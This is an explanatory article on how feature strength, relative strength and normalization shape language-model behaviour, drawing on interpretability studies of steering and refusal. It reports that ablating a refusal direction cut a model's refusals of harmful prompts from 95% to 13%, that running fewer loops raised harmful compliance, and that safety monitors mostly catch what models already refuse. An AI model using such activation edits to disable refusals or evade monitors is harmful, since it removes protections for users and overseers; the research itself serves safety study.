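# Feature strength and feature presence in language models: which decides behavior, and what this means for safety

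## Features, directions and three measures of strength

Language models process text by updating long lists of numbers, called activations, layer by layer. Interpretability researchers look for human concepts in these activations, such as a language, a bridge in San Francisco, or the harmfulness of a request. A concept they can locate this way is a feature. Feature presence is whether the activations carry the concept at all, and feature strength is how much of it they carry. The distinction matters for safety because a model's activations can mark a request as harmful while the model still helps with it.

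*Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues, 2026) documents such a case with no attacker involved. The models it studies run one block of weights several times, feeding the output of each pass, or loop, into the next. The operator chooses the number of loops, and fewer loops take less compute. Ouro-1.4B-Thinking normally runs four. With two, it still solved 69% of a set of grade-school maths problems, down from 78%, but the share of harmful requests it helped with rose from 3.8% to 20.5%.

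The model's activations contained information about harm almost from the start. Azizi and colleagues fitted a simple classifier to these activations to separate harmful from harmless requests. After a single loop, the classifier ranked a random harmful request above a random harmless one 96.7% of the time, compared with 98.6% at full depth. Yet after that single loop, the model refused fewer than a third of the harmful requests.

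Part of the explanation may be that the signal was present but too weak. The team computed a direction in activation space associated with refusing. When they added a multiple of it after one loop, refusals of harmful requests rose from 32% to 91%, and refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. But the refusal direction had also moved. The direction computed after a single loop had a cosine of only 0.486 with the one at full depth, where 1 would mean that the two coincide. On two sibling models, adding the direction raised refusals of harmless requests about as much as refusals of harmful ones. A weak signal and a signal pointing the wrong way are therefore both possible explanations, and telling them apart requires some geometry.

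### Hidden states and the residual stream

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, at each layer, it holds one vector of numbers, the hidden state, written h here. In a mid-sized model h has a few thousand entries. Layers do not overwrite it. Each one reads h, computes an update and adds the update to what was already there, and the running sum is the residual stream. Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, write a layer as two additions, which in slightly different notation are:

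h′ = h + u(attention)

h″ = h′ + u(MLP)

The attention update brings in information from other tokens. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) update then works on each token separately.

The residual stream is a sum of updates, so each update's contribution can be studied separately. Weng and colleagues did this for 18 pairs of models, each consisting of a raw text predictor and the assistant that post-training made from it. Post-training did not systematically improve how well a classifier could read harmfulness from the updates. In all 18 pairs, though, it increased how much the MLP updates favored refusal words over compliance words on harmful requests compared with harmless ones. The raw models already separated harmful requests from harmless ones, but they mainly lacked a strong push from that distinction toward refusal.

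### Concepts as directions

The idea that a concept corresponds to a direction is older than current models. In word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word, the step from "king" to "queen" roughly equals the step from "man" to "woman", so a single vector can stand for the change of gender. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credit a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues with popularizing the general claim: neural networks represent features as directions in activation space. On this view a hidden state is approximately a weighted sum,

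h ≈ x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + x₃d₃ + …

where each d is a feature direction, a vector of length 1, and each x is the amount of that feature. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), the researcher Chris Olah restated the hypothesis as two properties: features combine by addition, and a feature becomes more intense by scaling. The scaling property is what gives "strength" a meaning. The direction settles which concept is at issue, and the distance along it settles how much.

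The hypothesis does not hold for every feature. Lee and colleagues list counterexamples, including language models that place the days of the week on a circle and recurrent networks that store a token's position in concentric shells. The weaker claim that it holds for some features has plenty of support but is hard to refute, because a failure for one concept is little evidence about others and new models keep replacing the ones already studied. Lee and colleagues therefore propose tying each claim to a particular model, layer, dataset and definition of the feature. The definition can matter a great deal. In a network trained on the board game Othello, linear classifiers told black stones from white with only 62 to 75% accuracy, but told "mine" from "yours" with 99% accuracy.

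*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion. Directions approximate some human-interpretable features, and their effects often grow steadily with strength over a useful range. Normalization, the rescaling of hidden states inside the model, may partly explain why training favors directions. This is enough reason to measure strength separately for each feature.

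### Norm, strength and relative strength

Take one feature direction d of length 1. Three numbers describe how a hidden state h stands in relation to it:

- The **norm**, r = ‖h‖, is the length of the whole hidden state, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. It does not depend on d.
- The **strength**, a = ⟨h, d⟩, is the projection of h onto d: multiply matching entries and add up the products. It measures how far h extends along d, and it is negative when h points away from d.
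- The **relative strength**, c = a / r, is the cosine of the angle between h and d. It lies between −1 and 1.

*A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (Aparin and Gaintseva, 2026) splits hidden states in the same way and calls c the angular concept score.

We can't say whether a model's behavior depends on magnitude or direction until we specify which magnitude we mean, because the norm r and the strength a are both magnitudes and behave differently. Suppose a hidden state h has norm r = 20 and strength a = 4 along d, so its relative strength is c = 4/20 = 0.20. The part of h at right angles to d then has length √(400 − 16) = √384, or about 19.6. Adding 6d leaves that part unchanged and raises the strength to 10, so the new norm is √(384 + 100) = 22 and the relative strength is 10/22, or about 0.45.

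Multiplying the whole hidden state by 1.1, without adding any of d, also gives a norm of 22, but the strength rises only to 4.4 and c stays at 0.20. The table below includes a third operation, adding 6d and then shrinking the result to the hidden state's original length. It also includes a second feature, at right angles to d, that starts with strength 5.

| Hidden state | Norm r | Strength a | Relative strength c | Second feature: strength | Second feature: relative strength |
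|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 4 | 0.20 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Add 6d | 22 | 10 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.23 |
| Multiply by 1.1 | 22 | 4.4 | 0.20 | 5.5 | 0.25 |
| Add 6d, shrink to norm 20 | 20 | 9.1 | 0.45 | 4.5 | 0.23 |

The norm alone cannot distinguish adding 6d from multiplying by 1.1. Adding 6d reduces the vector's angle from d from about 78 degrees to about 63, while multiplying strengthens every feature by 10% and leaves the vector's direction unchanged. Increasing the magnitude of one feature therefore changes the direction of the hidden state. It also makes the other features a slightly smaller share of the vector. The second feature keeps its strength of 5, but the vector is now longer.

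A feature's strength can rise while its relative strength falls. If a goes from 4 to 6 while the norm doubles from 20 to 40, c drops from 0.2 to 0.15. Which measure matters for behavior depends on what the later layers respond to, and most models normalize the hidden state before passing it to those layers.

The research literature does not use separate names for these quantities. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) uses "strength" for the multiplier on a vector added to the hidden state, which in the example would be the 6, not the resulting 10. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a safety training method, measures how active a harmfulness or refusal direction is by its cosine with the hidden state, which is relative strength.

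*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) points to the same ambiguity in a well-known study of refusal. Arditi and colleagues computed a single refusal vector and used it in two ways. They added it to hidden states at its original length, which affects the result. They also scaled it to length 1 and removed the hidden states' component along it, an operation that depends only on the vector's direction. Both interventions worked, and both became evidence for one "refusal direction". Yao and colleagues object only to treating the two operations as tests of the same claim.

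### Where a feature direction comes from

The commonest recipe is the difference of means. Collect prompts that show the concept and prompts that do not, run the model on both sets, average the hidden states of each set at a chosen layer and token, and subtract:

d = (μ₊ − μ₋) / ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖

Taimeskhanov and colleagues illustrate this with "code safety", using safe prompts for μ₊ and malicious ones for μ₋. Dividing the difference between the two averages by its length gives a unit vector and discards the size of the difference. Anything else that differs between the two sets of prompts can also end up in d, a problem that *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) calls contamination by other latent factors.

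The token from which a direction is extracted can change which concept it represents. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the formatting after the instruction. They found a harmfulness direction at the earlier token and a refusal direction at the later one. To check that the two differ, they appended a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the request could cause harm. Pushing the hidden states along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer from "No" to "Certainly". Pushing along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although the same push produced refusals on ordinary prompts.

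Another source of directions is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a concept from hidden states. A linear probe computes σ(⟨w, h⟩ + b), where w is a vector of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps the result to between 0 and 1. Scaled to length 1, w can serve as a feature direction. However, Yao and colleagues show that it is a different kind of object from a difference of means, because the two respond differently to a change of coordinates. Suppose we multiply the first coordinate of every hidden state by ten. A vector meant for adding to hidden states must then grow tenfold in that coordinate to have the same effect, while the probe's weight there must shrink to a tenth to give the same reading. The two vectors are therefore not interchangeable, even if their cosine is high.

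Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find many directions at once without labeled examples. An SAE is a small network that learns to rewrite a hidden state as a sum of a few features out of a very large stock. Its encoder computes an activation for each feature i, and its decoder rebuilds the hidden state from those activations:

fᵢ = max(0, ⟨eᵢ, h⟩ + bᵢ)

h ≈ b + f₁W₁ + f₂W₂ + …

The feature's direction is the decoder column Wᵢ scaled to length 1, and its activation value is fᵢ times the column's original length. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to a one-layer model. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's mid-sized production model, with up to 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 of these were active on any one token.

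An SAE activation is close in spirit to strength but is not the same number. The encoder reads with its own weights eᵢ, subtracts a learned offset in many cases, and cuts everything negative to zero. A plain projection has no such filter, and it picks up overlap between features. Projecting the weighted sum onto d₁ gives

a = x₁ + x₂⟨d₂, d₁⟩ + x₃⟨d₃, d₁⟩ + …

so a second feature with x₂ = 10 and an overlap of 0.1 adds 1 to the measured strength of the first, even if the first is absent. Low readings deserve suspicion for this reason. SAEs do not escape the problem entirely. Templeton and colleagues found that their features became less specific as activations weakened: the strongest activations of a Golden Gate Bridge feature were nearly all references to the bridge, while weak ones included other landmarks. They offer overlap as one possible cause, alongside imperfect training and the chance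 that the model uses weak activation to express low confidence.

### Reading a feature and changing it

Probing tests whether a linear classifier that researchers train can detect a concept in a model's hidden states at a given layer and token. Success shows that information about the concept is available there, but the model's later layers may not use it. A probe can also be very accurate when the signal is faint, because it needs only a consistent difference between two groups of hidden states, even a small one.

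Steering changes hidden states while the model runs. The standard form replaces h with h + αd, where α is the steering coefficient, and the later layers then compute from the new state. A related intervention, usually called ablation, replaces h with h − ⟨h, d⟩d, which sets the strength to zero. When Azizi and colleagues ablated the refusal direction in the model Ouro-1.4B at full depth, refusals of harmful prompts fell from 95% to 13%. Such tests give evidence about cause and effect that probing cannot, especially with a control that adds a random vector of equal length. Azizi and colleagues used this control when they added the refusal direction back. But as Aparin and Gaintseva stress, adding a vector changes both angle and norm, so a successful steering experiment does not by itself show which change caused the effect. The effect of a given coefficient on c also depends on the length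 of the state. Adding 6d to the example state raises c from 0.20 to 0.45, but adding it to a state ten times as long would raise c only to 0.23.

### Encoded, used, and strong enough

These tools leave three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is what information the hidden states encode. Probes and SAEs can be used to test this, and positive results are easy to get. Templeton and colleagues found features for deception and power-seeking but cautioned against reading much into their existence, since there is a difference between "knowing about lies, being capable of lying, and actually lying".

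Another question is which of the represented information the model uses. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested this in the open model OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the hidden state between matched requests. The swapped parts came from a small set of directions that carry moral content. As the swaps covered more of these directions, their effect on the model's moral judgments grew, but their effect on refusal leveled off at what a single harm direction could account for. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral directions. A Llama model in the same study appeared to draw on broad moral content when refusing, so the pattern isn't universal.

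A measurement in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) gives some indication of how strong a feature must be to affect behavior. Karne read a harmfulness direction in Gemma-4-31B-IT and expressed the readings in standard deviations of the readings on benign prompts. Harmful requests that the model refused averaged between +3.1 and +4.9, depending on how bluntly they were worded, while those it answered averaged between +1.2 and +1.5. The harm signal was present in both groups but much weaker in the second. These are correlations, so they don't show whether raising a reading of +1.3 to +4 would have caused a refusal, or whether something else in the wording caused both the weak reading and the compliance.

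## How normalization and norm growth change what strength means

Most models normalize each hidden state before passing it to an attention or MLP block, so how strong a feature must be to affect the block depends on what else the state contains. The norm of the hidden state also tends to grow from layer to layer, so a feature can become weaker relative to the rest of the state even if no layer changes it.

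### What a block reads

Two rescaling formulas are in common use. GPT-2 uses the older one, LayerNorm, while Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 use RMSNorm. For a hidden state h with n entries and norm r, and leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

RMSNorm(h) = g ⊙ h / √((h₁² + … + hₙ²) / n) = √n · g ⊙ (h / r)

LayerNorm(h) = g ⊙ (h − μ) / σ + b

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of h. The model learns the list of gains g and the list of offsets b in training, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. The two formulas are similar in practice. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli, 2024) showed that subtracting the mean removes the part of h that points along the vector (1, 1, …, 1). In the seven models it examined, hidden states had on average almost nothing along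 that vector, so there was little to remove.

Multiplying the whole hidden state by 1.2 doesn't change the output of either formula. In RMSNorm, h and r are both multiplied by 1.2, so the factor cancels. In LayerNorm, the same happens with h − μ and σ.

By the same algebra, and ignoring the gains, the projection of the normalized state onto a feature direction d is √n · a / r, which is √n · c. So a block responds to the feature's relative strength. The earlier example state has strength 4 and norm 20, so in a model with n = 4,096 the projection is 64 × 0.20 = 12.8. Doubling the whole state raises the strength to 8 and the norm to 40, which leaves the projection at 12.8. Adding 6d to the original state instead raises the projection to about 29.

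### The argument that only direction matters

From here it is a short step to the view that a hidden state's length does nothing. Vu and Nguyen (2025), in *Angular Steering*, come close to it when they motivate a steering method that rotates hidden states instead of adding vectors to them. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Every attention and MLP block reads a normalized hidden state.
2. Normalization discards the state's length.
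3. So length is idle, and direction alone determines what the model computes.

Vu and Nguyen write that normalization "highlights direction, not magnitude, as the core representational unit".

The first premise holds for the standard design, known as pre-norm, in which each block normalizes its own input and the model normalizes once more before predicting the next token. The second premise follows from the formulas. Gupta and colleagues point out that the learned gains can't restore the discarded length, because the gains are the same for every token while the length varies from token to token.

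Even if the conclusion "direction, not magnitude" is correct, it is about the norm r, not the strength of a particular feature, which Vu and Nguyen measure by projection. So it gives no reason to think that a weak feature works as well as a strong one.

But the conclusion doesn't follow from the premises anyway. Normalization happens on a side branch. The block computes its update u from a normalized copy of h, but adds u to h at its original length:

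h′ = h + u(Norm(h))

*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) states that in pre-norm models "the residual stream itself is never normalised". Vu and Nguyen give the same update equation in their background section.

Now multiply h by some factor s before the block reads it. The block receives the same input, so it produces the same u, and the sum becomes

h′ = s·h + u = s·(h + u/s)

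The next block normalizes this sum, which removes the s in front of the bracket but leaves the s under u. Lengthening the state by a factor of s therefore has the same effect on the next block as dividing the update by s. With s = 1.2, 1/s is 0.833, so the update loses about 17% of its relative weight. For example, an update of length 6 at right angles to a state of norm 20 turns that state by 16.7 degrees, but it turns a state of norm 24 by only 14.0 degrees.

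A longer hidden state is therefore harder for later layers to rotate. Scaling up a hidden state leaves the relative strengths of the features already in it unchanged, but makes whatever later layers add weaker by comparison. This weakening occurs at each later layer, so scaling matters most early in the network and has no effect just before the final normalization.

*Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (Figliolia and Millidge, 2026) argues that the pre-norm design is flawed because a block gives the same update to two tokens whose states have the same direction but different lengths. That update may turn the shorter state a lot and the longer one very little. The block can't correct for this because its input carries no information about length. At best, training fits the size of the block's updates to the typical norm at that layer, so it turns tokens with unusual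 norms too much or too little. Figliolia and Millidge expect the effect to be especially severe in looped models, the kind in which running fewer loops weakened refusal, because norms can vary more between tokens in those models.

Their alternative design tracks length separately and scales each update to the current state. In training runs at five depths, from 18 to 40 layers, it always reached a lower training loss than a standard baseline, with the largest gain in the deepest model. That fits their diagnosis. But the design also removes the part of each update that points along the existing state and adds a learned gate, so the gain may not come only from the way it handles length.

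McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, defend a more careful version of the direction argument. They write that what a model computes depends on direction "far more than on its scale", and that length is "close to free" when the model runs. Length does matter in training, because the learning signal that passes back through a normalization layer shrinks in proportion to the state's length. Their description of the running model seems fair for a single block, but less clearly so over dozens of layers, since making a state 20% longer reduces the relative effect of each update added to it. Only experiments that change length and angle separately can show how much this shifts behavior.

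### How fast norms grow

We should expect some norm growth from addition alone. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates how much by assuming that each layer adds an independent random vector of length 1. After L layers the expected squared norm is L, so the norm is about √L, and a further layer would need an update of about that length to overwrite the state. Real updates depend on the state, because each block computes its update from it. Figliolia and Millidge note that updates pointing partly along the existing state make the norm grow faster than updates at right angles to it.

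In GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, the norm grows much faster than √L. Between layers 5 and 41 it rises by about 4.5% a layer, which compounds to almost a factor of five. Updates of fixed length at right angles to the state would increase it by a factor of about 2.6 over the same layers.

Interpretability researchers documented this growth in 2023 by running dozens of prompts through the model and plotting the norm at every layer. They left the first token out of their averages because it behaves differently. They then looked for the source of the growth in the weights. In the attention blocks, the matrices that determine what one token passes to another grew at roughly the same rate as the attention updates. When the researchers fed random vectors of identical length into each MLP block, the outputs grew at the observed rate from layer 30 to layer 43. Both results suggest that training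 built the growth into the weights. However, the random vectors produced much larger outputs than real text does, and none of the MLP weight matrices grew at the expected rate when measured individually.

Their favored explanation is that overshadowing an old feature is easier than erasing it. To erase a vector v, a later block has to add exactly −v. But the block reads only a normalized copy of the state, in which v is divided by an unknown length, so its input doesn't determine how long −v should be. Later blocks can write everything new a few percent larger than before without that information, which makes the old features relatively weaker.

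The researchers offered this as a guess. Weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, counts against it somewhat because it should discourage ever-larger updates. However, developers often exempt the normalization gains from the penalty, so updates could still grow through them. Some EleutherAI models challenge the guess more directly, because their norm falls over part of the network. Later blocks must be cancelling something for the norm to fall, which suggests that these models can predict the length well enough to erase at least part of what is there.

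Norm growth is common in pre-norm models. Gupta and colleagues passed a million tokens of Wikipedia text through models from GPT-2 XL to Llama-3-8B and found that norms grew across layers, with extreme growth in GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. Vu and Nguyen found norm growth in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on both harmful and harmless prompts. They cite it as a reason a steering coefficient tuned at one layer may not suit another.

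### How long an unrenewed feature lasts

Suppose an early layer writes a feature with strength a, and no later layer adds to it or subtracts from it. Its strength stays at a while the norm grows. At 4.5% a layer, its relative strength after k more layers is

cₖ = c₀ / 1.045ᵏ

This falls to half when 1.045ᵏ = 2, so k = ln 2 / ln 1.045 ≈ 15.7, or about 16 layers. If GPT-2 XL wrote a feature at layer 5 and no later layer added to it, the feature would have about a fifth of its original relative strength at layer 41.

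The rate depends heavily on the growth pattern. The table below compares steady 4.5% growth with a model in which every layer adds an update of length 1 at right angles to the state, so the norm after layer l is √(1 + l). In the second case, the feature enters at layer 10.

| Layers since the feature was written | Relative strength left, norm growing 4.5% a layer | Relative strength left, updates of fixed length |
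|---|---|---|
| 4 | 84% | 86% |
| 8 | 70% | 76% |
| 16 | 49% | 64% |
| 32 | 24% | 51% |

The most doubtful assumption behind the 16-layer figure is that nothing renews the feature, which may not hold in a real model. To produce 4.5% growth from updates at right angles to the state, each layer would have to add a vector about 30% as long as the state. The actual updates in GPT-2 XL are too small for that, so they must point partly along the existing state, and an update along the state strengthens every feature in it proportionally. It is unclear how much this strengthens a given feature, because the overlap could lie mostly along a few dominant directions that all hidden states share, in which case a refusal feature would gain little. Attention can also copy the feature from another token.

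Another assumption is that later blocks are as sensitive to the feature as earlier ones. If a fact from layer 5 is useful at layer 40, training can give layer 40 larger weights along the feature's direction. The feature may then still matter at low relative strength, even though it makes up a smaller share of the block's input.

Whatever the true rate of norm growth, raw strength alone can mislead. If the raw projection of a harm feature stays constant from layer to layer, someone tracking it might conclude that the signal reached the later layers intact, even though its strength relative to the norm could have fallen to a quarter.

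### Why deep layers change so little

Norm growth also limits what late layers can add. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested the remaining network on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a deep layer usually lowered the score very little. They also measured the angle between hidden states at different layers. In DeepSeek-7B, it fell below 36 degrees after layer 18. In LLaMA2-13B, it was close to zero throughout the final third of the network.

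They attribute this to pre-norm. BERT-Large, an older model that normalizes after each addition and so does rescale the residual stream, showed the reverse pattern, in which deep layers mattered and early ones mattered less. The team then trained two small models that differed only in where normalization sits and found the same contrast, so data or size is unlikely to explain the difference.

The paper's theory is looser than its experiments. It assumes that hidden states and weights are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Under that assumption, the variance of a hidden state's entries grows at least linearly and at most exponentially with depth. If the growth is exponential, deep blocks come close to identity maps, so their output is nearly the same as their input. The abstract refers to exponential growth, but the lemma gives only the range.

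The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies each normalized input at layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. In a model with a billion parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 17.02 to 15.71. Researchers disagree about whether it does so by making deep layers contribute more. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) reports that the method concentrates computation in earlier layers instead, and *LayerRoPE* (2026) found that models trained with it got worse beyond 96 layers. The underlying observation that deep layers contribute little has better support. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, also found that layers in the second half of a network contribute much less to the residual stream than layers in the first half.

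The ratio of an update's length to the state's length determines whether late layers write too strongly, as in the overshadowing explanation, or too weakly, as in this one. If updates grow in step with the state's norm, each layer keeps turning the state by a similar angle and old features fade quickly, as seems to happen through much of GPT-2 XL. If updates grow more slowly than the norm, late layers turn the state less and less, and old features last longer. A safety-relevant feature can therefore end up weak because later layers outweighed it, or because the state was already too long for the update that wrote the feature to turn it much.

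An update that turns the state only slightly can still matter, because it may lie along the one direction that separates a refusal from an answer. Removing a layer without lowering the model's MMLU score is therefore poor evidence that the layer does nothing for refusal.

Newer designs change these numbers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that the team behind the Kimi models called the shrinking share of each layer "dilution" and replaced the plain sum with a weighted selection over earlier layers' outputs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that normalizes each block's input and output, and shrinks the residual stream in proportion to the square root of the number of blocks so far. This keeps the norm in a reasonable range. But shrinking a whole hidden state doesn't change the relative strengths of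 the features in it, so old features may still lose their share even when the norm stays flat.

### Taking LayerNorm out

If normalization made direction matter, removing it should change a model drastically. In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this on all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They replaced σ, which LayerNorm computes separately for each token, with a fixed average. With σ fixed, a block responds to the length of the state, and therefore to strength rather than relative strength.

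Replacing all the normalization layers at once broke the models beyond repair, so the team replaced them one at a time and fine-tuned in between, for 300 to 800 steps in total. The finished models predicted text almost as well as the best comparison model of the same size, with a loss 0.03 to 0.1 higher on a filtered set of documents. Fine-tuning for longer did not close the gap.

So GPT-2 models can work without discarding length. But the fine-tuning also made the lengths more alike, so this result doesn't prove that length never mattered in the originals. In the ordinary GPT-2 Medium, the first token's norm jumps from about 500 to 3,600 early on, while in the version without LayerNorm it stays between roughly 300 and 500. The training included a penalty on uneven norms, though the norms evened out without it too. When all tokens at a layer have about the same norm, strength and relative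 strength are proportional to each other, and dividing by a fixed average gives nearly the same result as dividing by the true length. The altered models may be running much the same computation as the originals, on states that no longer need normalizing.

The models without LayerNorm were also overconfident, partly because they lack a mechanism that depends on the length of the hidden state. The last MLP block of GPT-2 contains a few "confidence neurons", which have large weights and shift the scores of all possible next tokens by about the same amount. An equal shift doesn't change the probabilities, but the neurons' output also makes the hidden state longer. The final normalization then scales down everything else in it, which lowers the relative strength of all the other features and evens out the predictions. When Baroni and colleagues fixed the three most important of these neurons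 at their average values, the original GPT-2 Medium became worse at predicting text, while the version without LayerNorm was unaffected.

All of this evidence comes from GPT-2, a small and old model family. The largest altered model also failed so badly on a handful of unusual sequences that its average loss on one unfiltered dataset rose from 2.4 to 130.

### Tokens with enormous norms

In most pre-norm models, a few tokens, usually including the first, have hidden states far longer than those of other tokens. A handful of entries, called massive activations, account for nearly all of that length. A widely used definition from 2024 requires an entry to exceed 100 in size and be at least 1,000 times the median at its layer. As McClendon and colleagues note, smaller models show the same pattern at lower values, so these cutoffs don't apply to them.

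*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced how such entries appear and disappear in Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write the huge values. The residual stream then carries them through the middle of the network, where other blocks' contributions to the same entries are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or a few blocks write the same values with the opposite sign, and the state returns to an ordinary length. The effect depends more on a token's position than on its meaning. In each of the seven models tested, at least 98% of the vocabulary triggered it when placed first in the text.

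That last step is erasure by subtraction, which should be difficult if the overshadowing explanation is right. These values are a special case because they hardly vary. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that in Qwen3-4B the first token's state keeps almost the same norm and direction through the middle layers, whatever the input. A late block can therefore learn to subtract one fixed vector, which wouldn't work for a feature whose size depends on what the user wrote.

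While massive activations last, they are far larger than everything else in the state. If one of them adds 2,000 to the example state, the relative strength of a feature with strength 4 drops from 0.20 to 0.002. Sun, Canziani and colleagues observed directly that once the early blocks had written the huge values, the affected tokens' states pointed in nearly the same direction, with cosines approaching 1. The differences between these tokens were still in the residual stream but were almost absent from the blocks' normalized input.

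The models don't seem to need values this large. When the same team trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, normalizing block outputs as well as inputs cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, and perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8. Turning off weight decay raised the largest activation to 12,275, with a perplexity of 10.4. Past a certain point, making a vector longer changes little in what the model computes, as expected from the direction argument for tokens that normalization has already turned into a nearly constant vector.

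These tokens can badly distort a measurement of feature strength. If a feature direction overlaps with the massive direction by 0.01, it picks up 20 units from an activation of 2,000, which is five times the strength of the feature in the example. Anyone who averages strengths or norms over a whole prompt should leave these tokens out or report them separately.

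## Experiments that separate direction from length

Two studies from 2026 varied the length and direction of hidden states separately. Aparin and Gaintseva trained separate probes on direction and length, then steered models to a fixed angle at several lengths. Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, either rotated or rescaled hidden states, moving them the same distance each way, and compared the damage. Both studies found that direction mattered more for most, but not all, of what they measured.

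### Probes that read only direction or only length

Aparin and Gaintseva used seven models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Their four datasets were TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for positive or negative sentiment. For each of the 28 combinations they trained three linear probes: one on the raw hidden state h, one on the normalized state h/r, which keeps the direction and discards the length, and one on the norm r alone. Four of the combinations give an idea of the results:

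| Model and dataset | Raw state | Normalized state | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, TruthfulQA | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, SST-2 | 91.5% | 91.4% | 51.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B-it, CivilComments | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, IMDB | 91.2% | 91.0% | 52.4% |

Discarding the length never changed accuracy by more than 0.9 percentage points. Probes given only the length scored between 45% and 58%, close to guessing.

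For the Llama and Qwen models, the match between raw and normalized probes is less informative than it looks, because their states vary little in length. At the layer Aparin and Gaintseva later steered, the standard deviation of the last prompt token's norm was only 6 to 9% of the mean. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) reports a similar spread of 1.7 to 8.0% in Llama-3.1-8B after the first three layers. Dividing states of nearly equal length by their length is almost the same as dividing them by a constant, which makes no difference to a linear probe.

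Gemma-2-9B-it provides the best test because its norms varied by 53%, perhaps because Gemma also normalizes each block's output. Even there, normalizing lowered probe accuracy by at most 0.9 points. However, the Gemma probes were already weak, with 58 to 75% accuracy.

The norm does hold information other than what a word is about. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) studied embeddings that assign one fixed vector to each word. It found that the squared norm reflects how much a word reveals about its neighbors, measured by how far the distribution of words near it departs from the overall distribution. Words that appear in many different contexts have shorter vectors than words with distinctive contexts. The norm was useful for picking out keywords and proper nouns.

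Vardhan and Teja found a weaker signal of this kind in Pythia-410M, a small open language model. They trained probes to identify a token's part of speech, where guessing would be 16.7% accurate. Probes using only the norm were 29.7% accurate, compared with 81.6% for direction alone and 82.3% for the full state. Accuracy from the norm alone was highest near the start and end of the network, at up to 40%, and fell to between 19 and 20% from layer 8 to layer 20.

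### Steering to a fixed angle

To test how direction and length affect what a model does, Aparin and Gaintseva turned to steering. They wrote each hidden state as

h = r · (c·d + √(1 − c²) · v)

where d is the feature direction, c is the relative strength, and v is a unit vector for everything in h at right angles to d. Then they replaced it with

h′ = βr · (γ·d + √(1 − γ²) · v)

Here γ is the target relative strength, and β multiplies the state's length. With β = 1, the state turns toward d and keeps its length, which the paper calls spherical steering. Changing β changes the length but not the angle.

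They compared this with adding αd, the usual method, in a version that picks a different α for each token so that the result has relative strength γ:

α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c)

The earlier example state has norm 20 and relative strength 0.20. For a target of γ = 0.7, the formula gives α ≈ 15.2, and addition raises the norm to 27.4. Spherical steering produces a state with the same direction but keeps the norm at 20. Addition leaves the part at right angles to d at 19.6, while spherical steering shrinks it to 14.3.

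The team steered every token at a layer three-quarters of the way through each model. They measured perplexity on ordinary text as a multiple of the unsteered model's, along with a task metric such as the share of continuations with positive sentiment. The table shows averages for spherical steering with different lengths.

| Target γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | Perplexity, β = 1 | Perplexity, β = 1.2 | Task gain, β = 1 | Task gain, β = 1.2 |
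|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10× | 1.10× | 1.12× | 1.6 points | 0.8 points |
| 0.3 | 1.76× | 1.71× | 1.69× | 6.0 points | 6.0 points |
| 0.5 | 9.82× | 7.98× | 6.21× | 6.7 points | 7.3 points |
| 0.7 | 262.5× | 151.8× | 83.5× | 3.5 points | 4.8 points |

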